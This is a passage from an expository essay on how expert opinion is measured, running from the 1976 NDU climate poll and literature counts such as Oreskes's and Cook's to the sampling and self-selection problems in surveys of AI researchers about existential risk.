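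One probable cause is anchoring. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they already have, and they usually adjust it too little. The NDU graph supplied such a number, because every path had to start where the measured curve stopped. A panelist who adjusted too little would have stayed near the temperatures of the late 1960s, narrowing the range and pulling the forecast towards no change. The first line could then anchor the second, and those two could anchor the third.

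The graph may also have limited the panelists' answers. Its vertical axis covered only one degree, from 0.2°C below the level of the early 1880s to 0.8°C above it, and the NDU staff gave no reason for that choice. Anyone who expected a larger change had to draw off the scale. But the five categories span 3°C, three times the range of the axis, so at least one panelist probably ignored its limits.

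The panelists also got no training or instructions in giving probabilities. Scientists use probability in their work, but few have practiced putting numbers on their own uncertainty. Weather forecasters are an exception. When experienced ones give a 20% chance of rain, it rains on about 20% of those days. Stewart and Glantz attribute this to training and constant feedback. Dutch forecasters who were new to probabilities did badly in the first year of an experiment and much better after detailed feedback on their results. Someone who forecast the climate of 2000 in 1976 would get no such feedback for 24 years.

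One easy way to improve the NDU poll might have been to ask panelists to write down reasons against their own answers. In a 1980 study by Koriat and colleagues, people who had to do this became better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The NDU questionnaire asked panelists for their reasoning but not for counterarguments, and similar instructions made no difference in the 1980 study.

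After the questionnaires came back, the staff narrowed the ranges further by joining three points with straight lines. In Stewart and Glantz's example, this gives zero probability to any change outside the range from 0 to 0.5°C, which the panelist is unlikely to have endorsed. A smooth curve through the same points has tails that taper, leaving some probability of a change outside that range.

Stewart and Glantz don't claim to know which way some changes to the poll would have moved the answers. Interviewers could have caught misunderstandings that a mailed form missed, and a second round could have let panelists respond to each other. For other flaws, they can predict the direction of the effect but not its size. They decline to estimate how overconfident the panel was, for example, saying that giving a number would make them "guilty of overconfidence" themselves. Their evidence comes from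 experiments on other tasks, and one of the study's organizers told them that the raw data no longer existed.

### What the average hid

Stewart and Glantz object most strongly to the averaging. The "large cooling" panelist's range ended below where the "large warming" panelist's began, so each thought the other's future practically impossible. Averaging produced a single hump near the middle, with a 10% chance at either end.

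A policymaker can't tell from that 10% whether everyone on the panel saw a small chance of large cooling, or one person was sure of it and most of the others dismissed it. The head counts suggest something closer to the second. With equal weights, one panelist out of 19 who was certain of large cooling would account for about five of the ten percentage points. The two cases call for different responses, and in the second the obvious next step is to find out what the lone dissenter knows or has got wrong.

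Weighting panelists by expertise did little to help. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.52, and averaging them made the panelists' weights more alike. Even when Stewart and Glantz counted everyone in the two warming groups four times as much as everyone else, the mean forecast rose only from 0.11 to 0.29°C. The result depended mainly on how many panelists held each view, and that depended on whom the staff had invited. The staff had chosen people for diversity, not as a representative sample, so the head counts don't show the balance of opinion among climate scientists.

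The NDU staff were right that averaging tends to preserve uncertainty or even overstate it. An average of 19 distributions covers the full range of all the panelists' answers, so it is normally wider than the typical panelist's own range. Stewart and Glantz reject the staff's statement and list averaging among the faults that reduce the spread of the results. They were comparing the NDU curve with a version that gave all five camps equal weight, and compared with that version it does bunch in the middle, because ten of the 19 panelists were there. Whether this is a distortion depends on whether one thinks a view held by one person should count as much as a view held by ten. A better objection is that averaging loses information about who disagreed with whom, which is true whatever the weights.

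### Groups of opinion instead of an average

Seven years later Stewart helped run a survey that handled disagreement differently. *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change* (Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione, 1992) reported the answers of 118 scientists, nine-tenths of them from the United States or Canada. The team recruited them through SCIENCEnet, an early computer network for ocean and atmospheric researchers.

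The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had predicted that the world would warm by 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade over the next century if emissions continued as usual. Respondents gave the probability that this range would prove correct. Those who answered below 90% also gave their own best estimate and range. The average probability was 59%, and answers ran from 0 to 100%.

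Stewart and colleagues then ran a cluster analysis, which groups people by how similar their answers are. For each of the 92 people who had answered in full, they used the probability, the best estimate and the width of the range. Three respondents with enormous ranges had probably misread the question. The other 89 fell into three groups.

| Group | Scientists | Average probability that the IPCC range is right | Average best estimate, per decade | Average width of range |
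|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of the IPCC | 13 | 22% | 0.06°C | 0.30°C |
| Most uncertain | 39 | 55% | 0.19°C | 0.57°C |
| Close to the IPCC | 37 | 85% | 0.33°C | 0.38°C |

The overall average of 59% describes the middle group fairly well but the other 50 people poorly. The grouping also separates two kinds of doubt that an average would combine. The sceptics were fairly sure that warming would be slow, while the middle group thought it might be slow or fast.

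A clustering procedure will produce groups from almost any data, and the groups will differ on the numbers used to form them. These groups also differed on questions the procedure hadn't used, which is better evidence of a real division. When asked whose opinion on warming they most respected, ten of the 37 people in the group close to the IPCC named Stephen Schneider, and none of the 13 sceptics did. Richard Lindzen, a well-known sceptic, had four mentions from the sceptics and one from the other group. People close to the IPCC also tended to agree that most of the scientific community expected substantial effects, while the sceptics tended to disagree, so asking experts what other experts think is not a reliable substitute for polling them.

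This survey had weaknesses too. It showed respondents the IPCC's figures before asking for theirs, which is as clear an anchor as the end of Mitchell's curve. Anyone who answered 90% or more also had less work to do, and answers clustered suspiciously at 90%. When the team wrote to a random sample of subscribers who hadn't replied, most of those who answered had never seen or read the questionnaire. The results are evidence that the three points of view existed, but Stewart and colleagues warn against treating the group sizes as shares of the profession.

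They also compared six earlier polls, starting with the NDU's. The share of experts expecting cooling had fallen sharply, from four of the NDU's 19 panelists to 1.9% of 331 researchers in a 1990 survey, and nobody in the new survey gave a best estimate below zero. Respondents still disagreed about the size of the warming in every poll that asked about it. In the 1990 survey, almost 40% gave at least a 75% chance to a warming of 2°C within a century, and about 30% gave it less than an even chance.

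Stewart and colleagues sorted 43 other questions from five recent polls, including their own, by topic and measured what share of respondents chose the most popular answer. Agreement was highest on policy, the topic furthest from the scientists' expertise, at 79%, and lowest on whether the evidence already showed human-caused warming, at 58%. Stewart and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement on policy was "empty agreement", because respondents were asked whether countries should reduce emissions without being told how or at what cost.

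The polls' sponsors could also choose which result to headline. Greenpeace asked 400 climate scientists whether business as usual might at some point run a serious risk of setting off a runaway greenhouse effect. Of the 113 who replied, 13% chose "probably", 32% "possibly" and 47% "probably not". Greenpeace announced that almost half of the scientists believed a runaway effect was possible, but an oil company could have used the same replies to announce that the most common answer was "probably not".

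## Counting positions in published papers

Poll results depend on who agrees to take part and how they read the questions. A count of published papers is easier to check, because anyone can collect the papers and their wording no longer changes. Peterson and colleagues used literature coding, which means sorting papers by the position they take, and classified 7 papers as cooling, 20 as neutral and 44 as warming. The procedure is fairly standard, and climate researchers have since used it on thousands of papers. Nobody appears to have published a similar count of positions on existential risk from AI, though several teams have sorted AI papers by topic or kind of risk.

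### How coders work

The researchers first write down the claim, precisely enough that two strangers would agree on what counts as accepting it. "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100" is precise enough, unlike "AI is dangerous", but few papers contain anything so specific. The researchers then choose a database, search terms and rules for excluding irrelevant papers that match the search. Ideally they publish these choices before reading any papers, since they could otherwise adjust the search to get the result they want.

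Two people then rate each paper using written definitions of the categories, without seeing the authors' names or each other's ratings. The team measures how well the two agree, settles disagreements by discussion or with a third rater, and reports the count for every category, including papers that take no position.

Simple percentage agreement between two raters is misleading when one category is much bigger than the others. That would be the case for AI risk, for example if the raters marked whether each of 100 abstracts takes a position on extinction from AI.

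| | Second rater: position | Second rater: no position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: position | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First rater: no position | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 abstracts, which sounds excellent. But someone who read nothing and marked all 100 "no position" would still agree with the first rater on 90. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

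kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own totals but assigned the labels at random. Here both would say "position" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "no position" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the rater who read nothing gets 0. Kappa describes these two raters more fairly than the 92% does, because they agreed on only 6 of the 14 abstracts that either of them thought took a position.

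A high kappa shows that the raters applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may not be sensible, and two raters can agree on everything because they share a prejudice.

### Oreskes and the 928 abstracts

In December 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published a one-page essay in Science on whether climate researchers disagreed about the cause of global warming. She tested the IPCC's conclusion that greenhouse gases were likely to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. She sorted 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 into six categories: explicit endorsement, impacts of climate change, proposals for limiting it, methods, ancient climates, and rejection. The first three made up 75% of the abstracts, and she counted all of them as accepting the conclusion, explicitly or implicitly. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none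 of the 928 rejected the conclusion.

The essay gave the search term as "climate change". A month later, Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) corrected it to "global climate change". For the years 1991 to 2011, a search for "climate change" finds 43,548 papers, more than three times as many as a search for "global climate change" or "global warming". Anyone who tried to check Oreskes's result with the term first printed would have retrieved a different set of papers.

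One critic, Benny Peiser, searched the same database and reported that several abstracts rejected or doubted the claim. According to Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, others then read those papers and found that they endorsed the claim or only reviewed earlier work, and Peiser withdrew his criticism.

The 75% endorsement figure is less robust than the finding of zero rejections. Oreskes admitted that someone writing about the effects of warming might privately think it natural, but pointed out that none of these authors argued that it was. A later team applied stricter rules to 894 papers from the same years, found with the same search phrase. They classified only 28% as endorsing and 72% as taking no position, and they also found no rejections.

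### Cook's larger count

The later team, led by John Cook, published its count in 2013. It searched the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for "global climate change" or "global warming" and found 12,465 papers from 1991 to 2011. It removed 521 that weren't peer-reviewed, weren't about climate or had no abstract, which left 11,944.

Twenty-four volunteers rated the abstracts, and half of them did more than 97% of the work. They saw only titles and abstracts, in random order. Two people placed each abstract on a seven-step scale, from an explicit statement that humans had caused most of the recent warming to an explicit statement that they had caused less than half. The two raters disagreed on 33% of the abstracts at first and 16% after comparing their ratings. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

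Cook's team also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text instead of the abstract. About 14% replied, and they rated 2,142 papers.

| Position on human-caused warming | All 11,944 abstracts | Abstracts of the 2,142 papers | The same 2,142 papers, rated by their authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 (32.6%) | 791 (36.9%) | 1,342 (62.7%) |
| None, or uncertain | 7,970 (66.7%) | 1,339 (62.5%) | 761 (35.5%) |
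| Rejects | 78 (0.7%) | 12 (0.6%) | 39 (1.8%) |
| Endorsing share of those that endorse or reject | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The study's famous 97.1% figure is slightly lower than the 98.0% in the table because Cook's team counted about 40 "uncertain" abstracts as taking a position. They estimated that number from a sample of 1,000.

The authors' ratings are the most useful part of the study for thinking about AI. Authors reported that more than half of the papers whose abstracts had seemed undecided or to take no position did endorse human-caused warming. So the lack of a position in an abstract was a poor guide even to the rest of the paper. Authors also reported more than three times as many rejections as the volunteers had found, although the total was still small. Only 14% of authors replied, so those who felt strongly either way may be overrepresented.

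### Tol's criticism and the reply

The main published criticism is Richard Tol's *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). Tol, an economist whose own work was among the papers counted, had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused warming, but he argued that Cook's team hadn't shown it. He said their search had missed about three-quarters of the papers on climate change and that the papers it found weren't representative, though he couldn't say which way this had biased the result. He also objected that the raters came from a website with a known position, and that some had read thousands of abstracts, so tiredness may have affected their judgement.

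Tol also recalculated the consensus at 91%. He estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong and corrected them in the proportions in which raters had changed their minds when settling disputes. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, showed that he had wrongly applied the same proportions to every category, including the 7,970 abstracts rated "no position". If 6.7% of those were wrong, that would be about 530, and Tol's method turned 293 of them into rejections. In the actual disputes, only 1.8% of contested "no position" abstracts had ended up as rejections, which would give about ten. The reply seems clearly right that correcting this error keeps the consensus at 97%, give or take a point.

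They also disagreed about the authors' ratings. Tol found that authors and volunteers had chosen different steps on the scale for 63% of the papers, with a kappa of only 0.10, and concluded that the data had failed the study's own test. Cook and colleagues answered that the volunteers had read only the abstracts, while the authors had rated their full papers. Both points hold. The individual ratings were unreliable, but most of the disagreement was about whether a paper endorsed the claim or took no position. The two groups split between endorsement and rejection on only 0.7% of the papers, so the errors hardly affected the headline figure.

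Tol's best objection is that most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or policies to limit it. An expert on carbon taxes can write a paper that assumes humans are warming the planet without having any evidence about it, and people who doubt the assumption are unlikely to study the subject. Among papers on methods and ancient climates, which Tol considered more relevant, the endorsing share was 93% to 94%. He lowered that to 90% by assuming that coders had misread those papers as often as the others. The short published reply doesn't address this objection.

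The breakdown of ratings in the reply supports Tol here. Of the 3,896 endorsements, 2,910 were implicit, 922 were explicit but did not say how much of the warming humans caused, and 64 stated that humans were the main cause. A journalist who wrote that 97% of papers find humans responsible for most of the warming would be describing the wording of only those 64 abstracts. The dispute casts doubt on the precision of "97%", but even on Tol's least favourable assumptions about nine in ten of the relevant papers agree, which is a consensus by any ordinary standard.

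### What to do with silent papers

Cook's team calculated the consensus only among papers that took a position on human-caused warming. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000 and reported a consensus above 99% as a share of all publications, which in effect counts papers with no position as agreeing. By that method, 99.3% of the abstracts in Cook's data would count as agreeing, because they don't reject human-caused warming. A sceptic could instead count abstracts with no position as not endorsing it, and report that only 32.6% do.

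How to count papers that take no position depends on why they take none. Researchers rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. Hardly any current paper on plate tectonics argues that the continents move, so a coder who counted silence as doubt would wrongly conclude that geologists doubt the theory. But authors may also be silent because they haven't thought about a question, think it silly, or are writing about something else. For climate papers, authors' ratings of their own work gave some evidence that silence often meant acceptance. No one has collected such evidence for AI.

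Suppose a team classifies 1,000 machine-learning papers and finds that 960 contain nothing about extinction, 30 treat it as a serious risk, 4 are undecided and 6 dismiss it.

| Rule for silent papers | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 of 40 | Three-quarters of AI papers that discuss extinction call the risk serious |
| Count them as unconcerned | 970 of 1,000 | 97% of AI papers show no concern about extinction |
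| Count them as not disagreeing | 994 of 1,000 | Fewer than 1% of AI papers dispute the danger |
| Count 50 of them, on ways to control AI, as implicit acceptance | 80 of 90 | Nearly nine in ten AI papers with a view accept the danger |

The last rule copies how Oreskes treated papers on limiting climate change. It would be much harder to defend for AI, because people want systems to follow instructions for many reasons, most of them unrelated to extinction. The first two headlines would probably appear on opposite sides of the same argument. Both would be based on correct calculations, but neither would show what the 960 authors who stated no position think.

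### Who writes about extinction, and where

The real proportion of papers with no stated position is probably at least as high as in the example. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 3,483 contained safety keywords, which is 3.4% of all the papers collected. That figure overstates the share at ordinary AI conferences, because three of the twelve specialise in safety or ethics. It also includes plenty of technical safety work that doesn't mention extinction.

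Most people who write about extinction were drawn to the subject in the first place. This is a more severe form of Tol's carbon-tax problem. A climate scientist can study clouds for other reasons and still produce evidence about global warming, but a computer scientist who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy has little reason to spend a year on a paper about it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any academic publications develop it systematically. They wrote the paper partly to fill that gap, and they also rebut some of the critics' arguments. If they are right about the gap, a count of journal articles would leave out many of the best-known sceptics.

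Papers are also not independent of one another. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, safety or ethics. A few dozen people who often write together could account for a good part of the papers counted, so a careful coder would count authors as well as papers.

Much of the relevant work also appears outside journals and conferences. Researchers at AI companies often publish reports on their employer's website, academics post preprints months before review, and some of the longest arguments about existential risk have taken place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Leaving these out excludes many of the people most worried about AI. But adding the forums without also adding newspaper columns and blogs by critics would bias the count toward worry, and a team that includes all of them is no longer measuring the scientific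 literature.

### What reviewers have counted so far

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) comes closest to a study of positions. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates, and kept 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. They recorded each paper's definitions of AI and risk, any probabilities and dates it gave, and its assumptions about society and the economy. They concluded that many of the claims were bold and poorly supported.

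That is an assessment of the arguments, and a reader can't convert it into percentages for and against. The reviewers also had their own view, that policymakers should pay less attention to worst cases. Cook's volunteers, by contrast, accepted the claim they were coding, and his team acknowledged that this might have influenced them. Two people could recode these 81 papers by position fairly quickly. It would be worth doing, though the result would describe authors who use the phrase "existential risk", not AI researchers in general.

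Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched more widely. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383. The biggest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors and oddities in data that make a system unreliable. Papers on existential risk were part of the smallest of eight groups, "undesirable behavior". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a much broader field than the public debate suggests, and their count supports this, although a search for "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of work on noisy data. An engineer who makes image recognition more reliable hasn't expressed a view on extinction, so the small size of the last group isn't evidence that the other authors consider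 it unlikely.

Other reviews catalogue risks. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), three researchers screened 1,781 documents and kept 86. Their search terms included "existential" and "extinction" risks, but they stated that they would not judge whether any risk was plausible. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. They coded who or what causes each risk, whether it is intentional, when it arises and what kind of harm it does, but not its likelihood or severity. More than three-quarters of the frameworks include something under "AI system safety, failures & limitations". A headline saying that most experts fear rogue AI would misread this figure, because the category also covers systems that are merely unreliable or hard to interpret, and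 people who compile lists of risks often include ones they think remote.

| Review | Papers or records found | Kept | What the coders recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 | 6,442 | Whether the topic is safety, ethics or both |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 | 383 | Type of safety problem and method |
| Uuk and colleagues | 1,781 | 86 | Categories and sources of large-scale risk |
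| Bareis and colleagues | 233 | 81 | Definitions, probabilities and assumptions |
| Slattery and colleagues | 17,288 | 74 | Causes and kinds of harm |

*Solving the Right Problem*, a review now under way from the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, includes posts from the Alignment Forum. But it collects documents that develop an account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and leaves out those that only cite or assume one. A paper arguing that AI could not cause such a catastrophe would have trouble qualifying. The finished review should give a good overview of the proposed dangers, but anyone who treated it as a sample of opinion would find near-unanimity because of how the documents were selected.

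These reviews also become outdated quickly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search in November 2023 and published in February 2025, and Bareis and colleagues took sixteen months from search to publication.

### Language models as coders

It isn't practical for people to read 100,000 papers, but language models can now do a first sort cheaply. Roytburg and Miller used one as a filter. No published study seems to have used one to classify AI papers by their position on existential risk, but results from classifying other kinds of text give some idea of the likely error rate.

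In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), two doctoral researchers in law sorted Reddit users' reactions to AI-generated legal advice into ten stances. The kappa between the two researchers was 0.66, and a language model's kappa against their agreed labels was 0.74. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students marked 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 94% of comparisons, the model was at least as close to three of the students as the fourth student was. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between model and human on one difficult distinction and 0.54 between two humans. On judgements like these, a model does about as well as a trained person, though trained people don't agree very well with each other.

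Finer categories are harder for both models and people to apply. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a model to code what companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. The model found 97% of the passages that mention a risk (its recall), and 82% of the passages it flagged did mention one (its precision). When it sorted the risks into ten types, its labels overlapped with the human ones by only a third. One person had made those human labels and then revisited each disagreement with the model, which may make the model look more accurate than it is. The two law researchers, working without a model, did little better at classifying types of risk, with an overlap of 36%.

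When a position is rare, false positives can also make up a large share of the papers a model flags. Take the 1,000 invented papers again, 40 of which discuss extinction. Suppose a model finds 97% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the papers that don't discuss it. It would return about 39 real cases and 19 false ones, so about a third of the flagged papers would not discuss extinction. Someone would have to read all 58 to find the errors, which is manageable. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) records whether studies checked their models against human labels, who produced the labels, and whether those people agreed. A count of AI papers ought to report all of this.

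A language model may also have something like a view on the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for a probability, and the typical answer was 10%. This doesn't prove that a model would misread papers to fit its view, just as the volunteers' beliefs didn't prove that they had misread abstracts. Researchers could easily test for this bias by giving the same papers to models with high and low estimates and comparing the codes.

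### Causes and forecasts

Literature coding works well for the claim that humans are causing global warming because scientists can test it. They compare temperature records with model predictions made with and without greenhouse gases, and report the results in their papers. If nearly all these papers reach the same conclusion, a count summarises the evidence as well as scientists' opinions.

No one can run the equivalent test on forecasts of extinction from AI, because such an extinction has never happened. Papers that mention it typically do so in the introduction, to explain why the work matters. Tol observed that academics usually go along with the prevailing view on matters peripheral to their own contribution, and an author presenting a new method for controlling AI has an obvious reason to mention the worst that might happen without it. Counting these sentences therefore partly measures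 how people in the field introduce their papers.

The categories also work poorly for forecasts, because a coder would put "AI may pose an existential risk" under "endorses" whatever probability the author had in mind. Recording stated probabilities instead would help, but most authors don't give any.

Coding papers would be more informative for narrower claims that AI researchers do test, such as whether current models mislead their evaluators in experiments, or whether a particular kind of training prevents this. The team would have to specify which models it meant, because a result from two years ago may no longer hold. Even if every paper agreed on such claims, the probability of extinction would remain uncertain, but forecasters would have firmer evidence to argue from.

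Cook's second step, writing to the authors, would be worth copying for AI, but with a different question. Asking people what their paper concludes about extinction is pointless if it never mentions the subject. The team would have to ask what they personally think, which would make this an expert survey, and six out of seven people might not reply, as happened to Cook.

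## Whom the surveys ask and who answers

Every expert survey draws its invitees from a list called the sampling frame. If the list leaves out people with different views, the results will be biased. They will also be biased if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, which is called nonresponse bias. Collecting more answers reduces chance error but does not correct either bias.

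### Authors of papers

AI researchers publish most of their work at conferences, so surveys usually contact people who have published there. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and about 18,500 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

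The list is hard to rig because nobody on the team had to judge whether someone was an expert. But it treats all authors alike, so a doctoral student who ran one experiment counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Respondents had typically worked in their area for about five years. The list also leaves out company engineers who don't publish, most researchers in AI ethics and policy, and safety researchers who post their work on forums. Adding the forum writers would presumably raise the estimates of risk, and adding the ethicists might lower them.

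Another bias affects everyone on the list. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a post presenting the results, Joshua Blake pointed out that the field selects for people who think AI is promising. People who expect AI to come to little tend to work on something else, which probably raises the estimates of risk. Some people who think AI is too dangerous to build also stay away, which lowers the estimates. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

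The UCL team used a much wider list of researchers, those with papers in an online repository. Karanam reports that over 4,000 people in more than 90 countries took part. According to AI Impacts, the response rate was 4%, which implies about 100,000 invitations. Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts page, criticises the UCL team for discarding about 20% of the completed questionnaires and for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. She leads ESPAI, so she isn't a neutral judge, but these are specific complaints that a reader can check. Her objection that the UCL team selected its own population is weaker, since her team also had to choose its six venues.

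The wider list suits a survey of how scientists in general see AI, but Karanam uses it to describe the concerns of "the people building it", for which it is less suitable. A chemist who uses machine learning to analyse spectra is not building advanced AI and has had less reason to think about where it leads. Including such people probably lowers the share who name existential risk as their main worry. The effect may be small, though, because Karanam found this share to be about the same in universities and in industry.

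Pew Research Center also drew its experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences, but only those living in the United States. It found them far more optimistic about AI than the American public. This sample leaves out most researchers in China and Europe. In ESPAI, people with a first degree from an Asian university gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those with one from North America or Europe. A survey limited to the United States might therefore find somewhat less worry than a worldwide one, though the difference would be smaller because many researchers in the United States took their first degree in Asia.

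### Diplomats, employees and signatories

Journalists also use "experts" for groups that overlap very little with conference authors. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report the views of 350 foreign policy experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked about AI and world politics in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that regulators and courts in individual countries would keep up with AI. The respondents split 46% to 54% on whether only a few actors will be able to develop the most advanced AI, which Brandt and Segal think reflects a disagreement about whether bigger models will keep getting better. Foreign policy experts know a good deal about treaties and regulators, but computer scientists, who were missing from the survey, would have been more useful on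 whether bigger models will keep improving.

Brandt and Segal's summary does not include the selection method or the number of people who declined. People who study international institutions may notice those institutions' failures more readily than engineers do, which would make the answers more pessimistic about governance. More than 70% of the respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change, but this does not mean they expect one.

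Staff at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they are an unusually self-selected group. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared employees of Anthropic with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

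The staff may be better informed, since they work with the technology every day. But people who doubted that AI would become powerful had little reason to join, and their absence pushes forecasts of its abilities up. The effect on estimates of danger is harder to guess. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now publicly traded and worth $1 trillion. The original purpose would attract worried people, while anyone who thought the work indefensible would stay away or leave, and employees who own shares have a reason to hope the danger is small. The key findings from Sacher and colleagues concern capabilities and jobs, so they don't show which way the staff's estimates of danger are skewed.

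One of those findings is less vulnerable to self-selection. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Self-selection can easily distort estimates of how many people hold a belief. It can also distort the measured link between two beliefs, but that is less likely.

Signatories of public statements are the most self-selected group of all. Many of the best-known people in AI signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but a list of signatories has no response rate. The list omits people who disagreed with the statement, never saw it, or didn't sign because their employer would have objected. Organisers of an opposing statement could collect names too. The list refutes the claim that no serious researcher is worried about extinction, but it can't show whether 5% or 60% of the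 field is worried.

### Builders, risk specialists and forecasters

The choice of list also depends on whose opinion ought to count. Grace and colleagues defend asking the people who build AI on the grounds that these people know the technology and have watched it progress. They add that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape the outcome. Karanam claims only that researchers' views show what concerns the people steering the technology.

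Others think that knowing how to build AI systems is the wrong kind of expertise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, argues that most AI researchers are experts in a branch of the subject other than safety. In his comparison, "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much AI experts know about the safety literature. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship. Field received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

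Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning or field | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% |
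| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Ordinary machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Ordinary machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Ordinary machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Ordinary machine learning | 43% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The lower half of the table shows that about two-fifths of these experts didn't know two standard terms from their own field, so some of their ignorance of safety terms may come from specialisation rather than neglect of safety in particular.

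People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that a good deal of scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That may be true of some people, but the data fit the opposite explanation about as well, that people who find the danger far-fetched are unlikely to read much about it. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. And when Field had respondents read a short passage about AI, in most cases a warning about its dangers, their opinions hardly changed. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but one would expect it to have some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

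Surveying only risk specialists raises the same doubt. The safety researchers in Field's survey, ten people at most, averaged 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. The specialists have read the most about the question, but many presumably chose the job because they were already worried.

Some people would rather survey good forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise, included superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Grace and colleagues cite its finding that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI specialists'. But accuracy on elections and oil prices a year ahead may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away, and nobody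 has a record of forecasting such events.

Stating a survey's purpose settles part of this dispute. If the purpose is to find out what AI researchers think, the survey has to ask AI researchers, whether or not they are right. Getting the best available estimate of the risk requires knowing how capable the systems will become, whether developers can control them and how governments will react, and no single group knows all of that. It seems better to survey several groups and report their answers separately than to argue about which are the real experts.

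### The arithmetic of nonresponse

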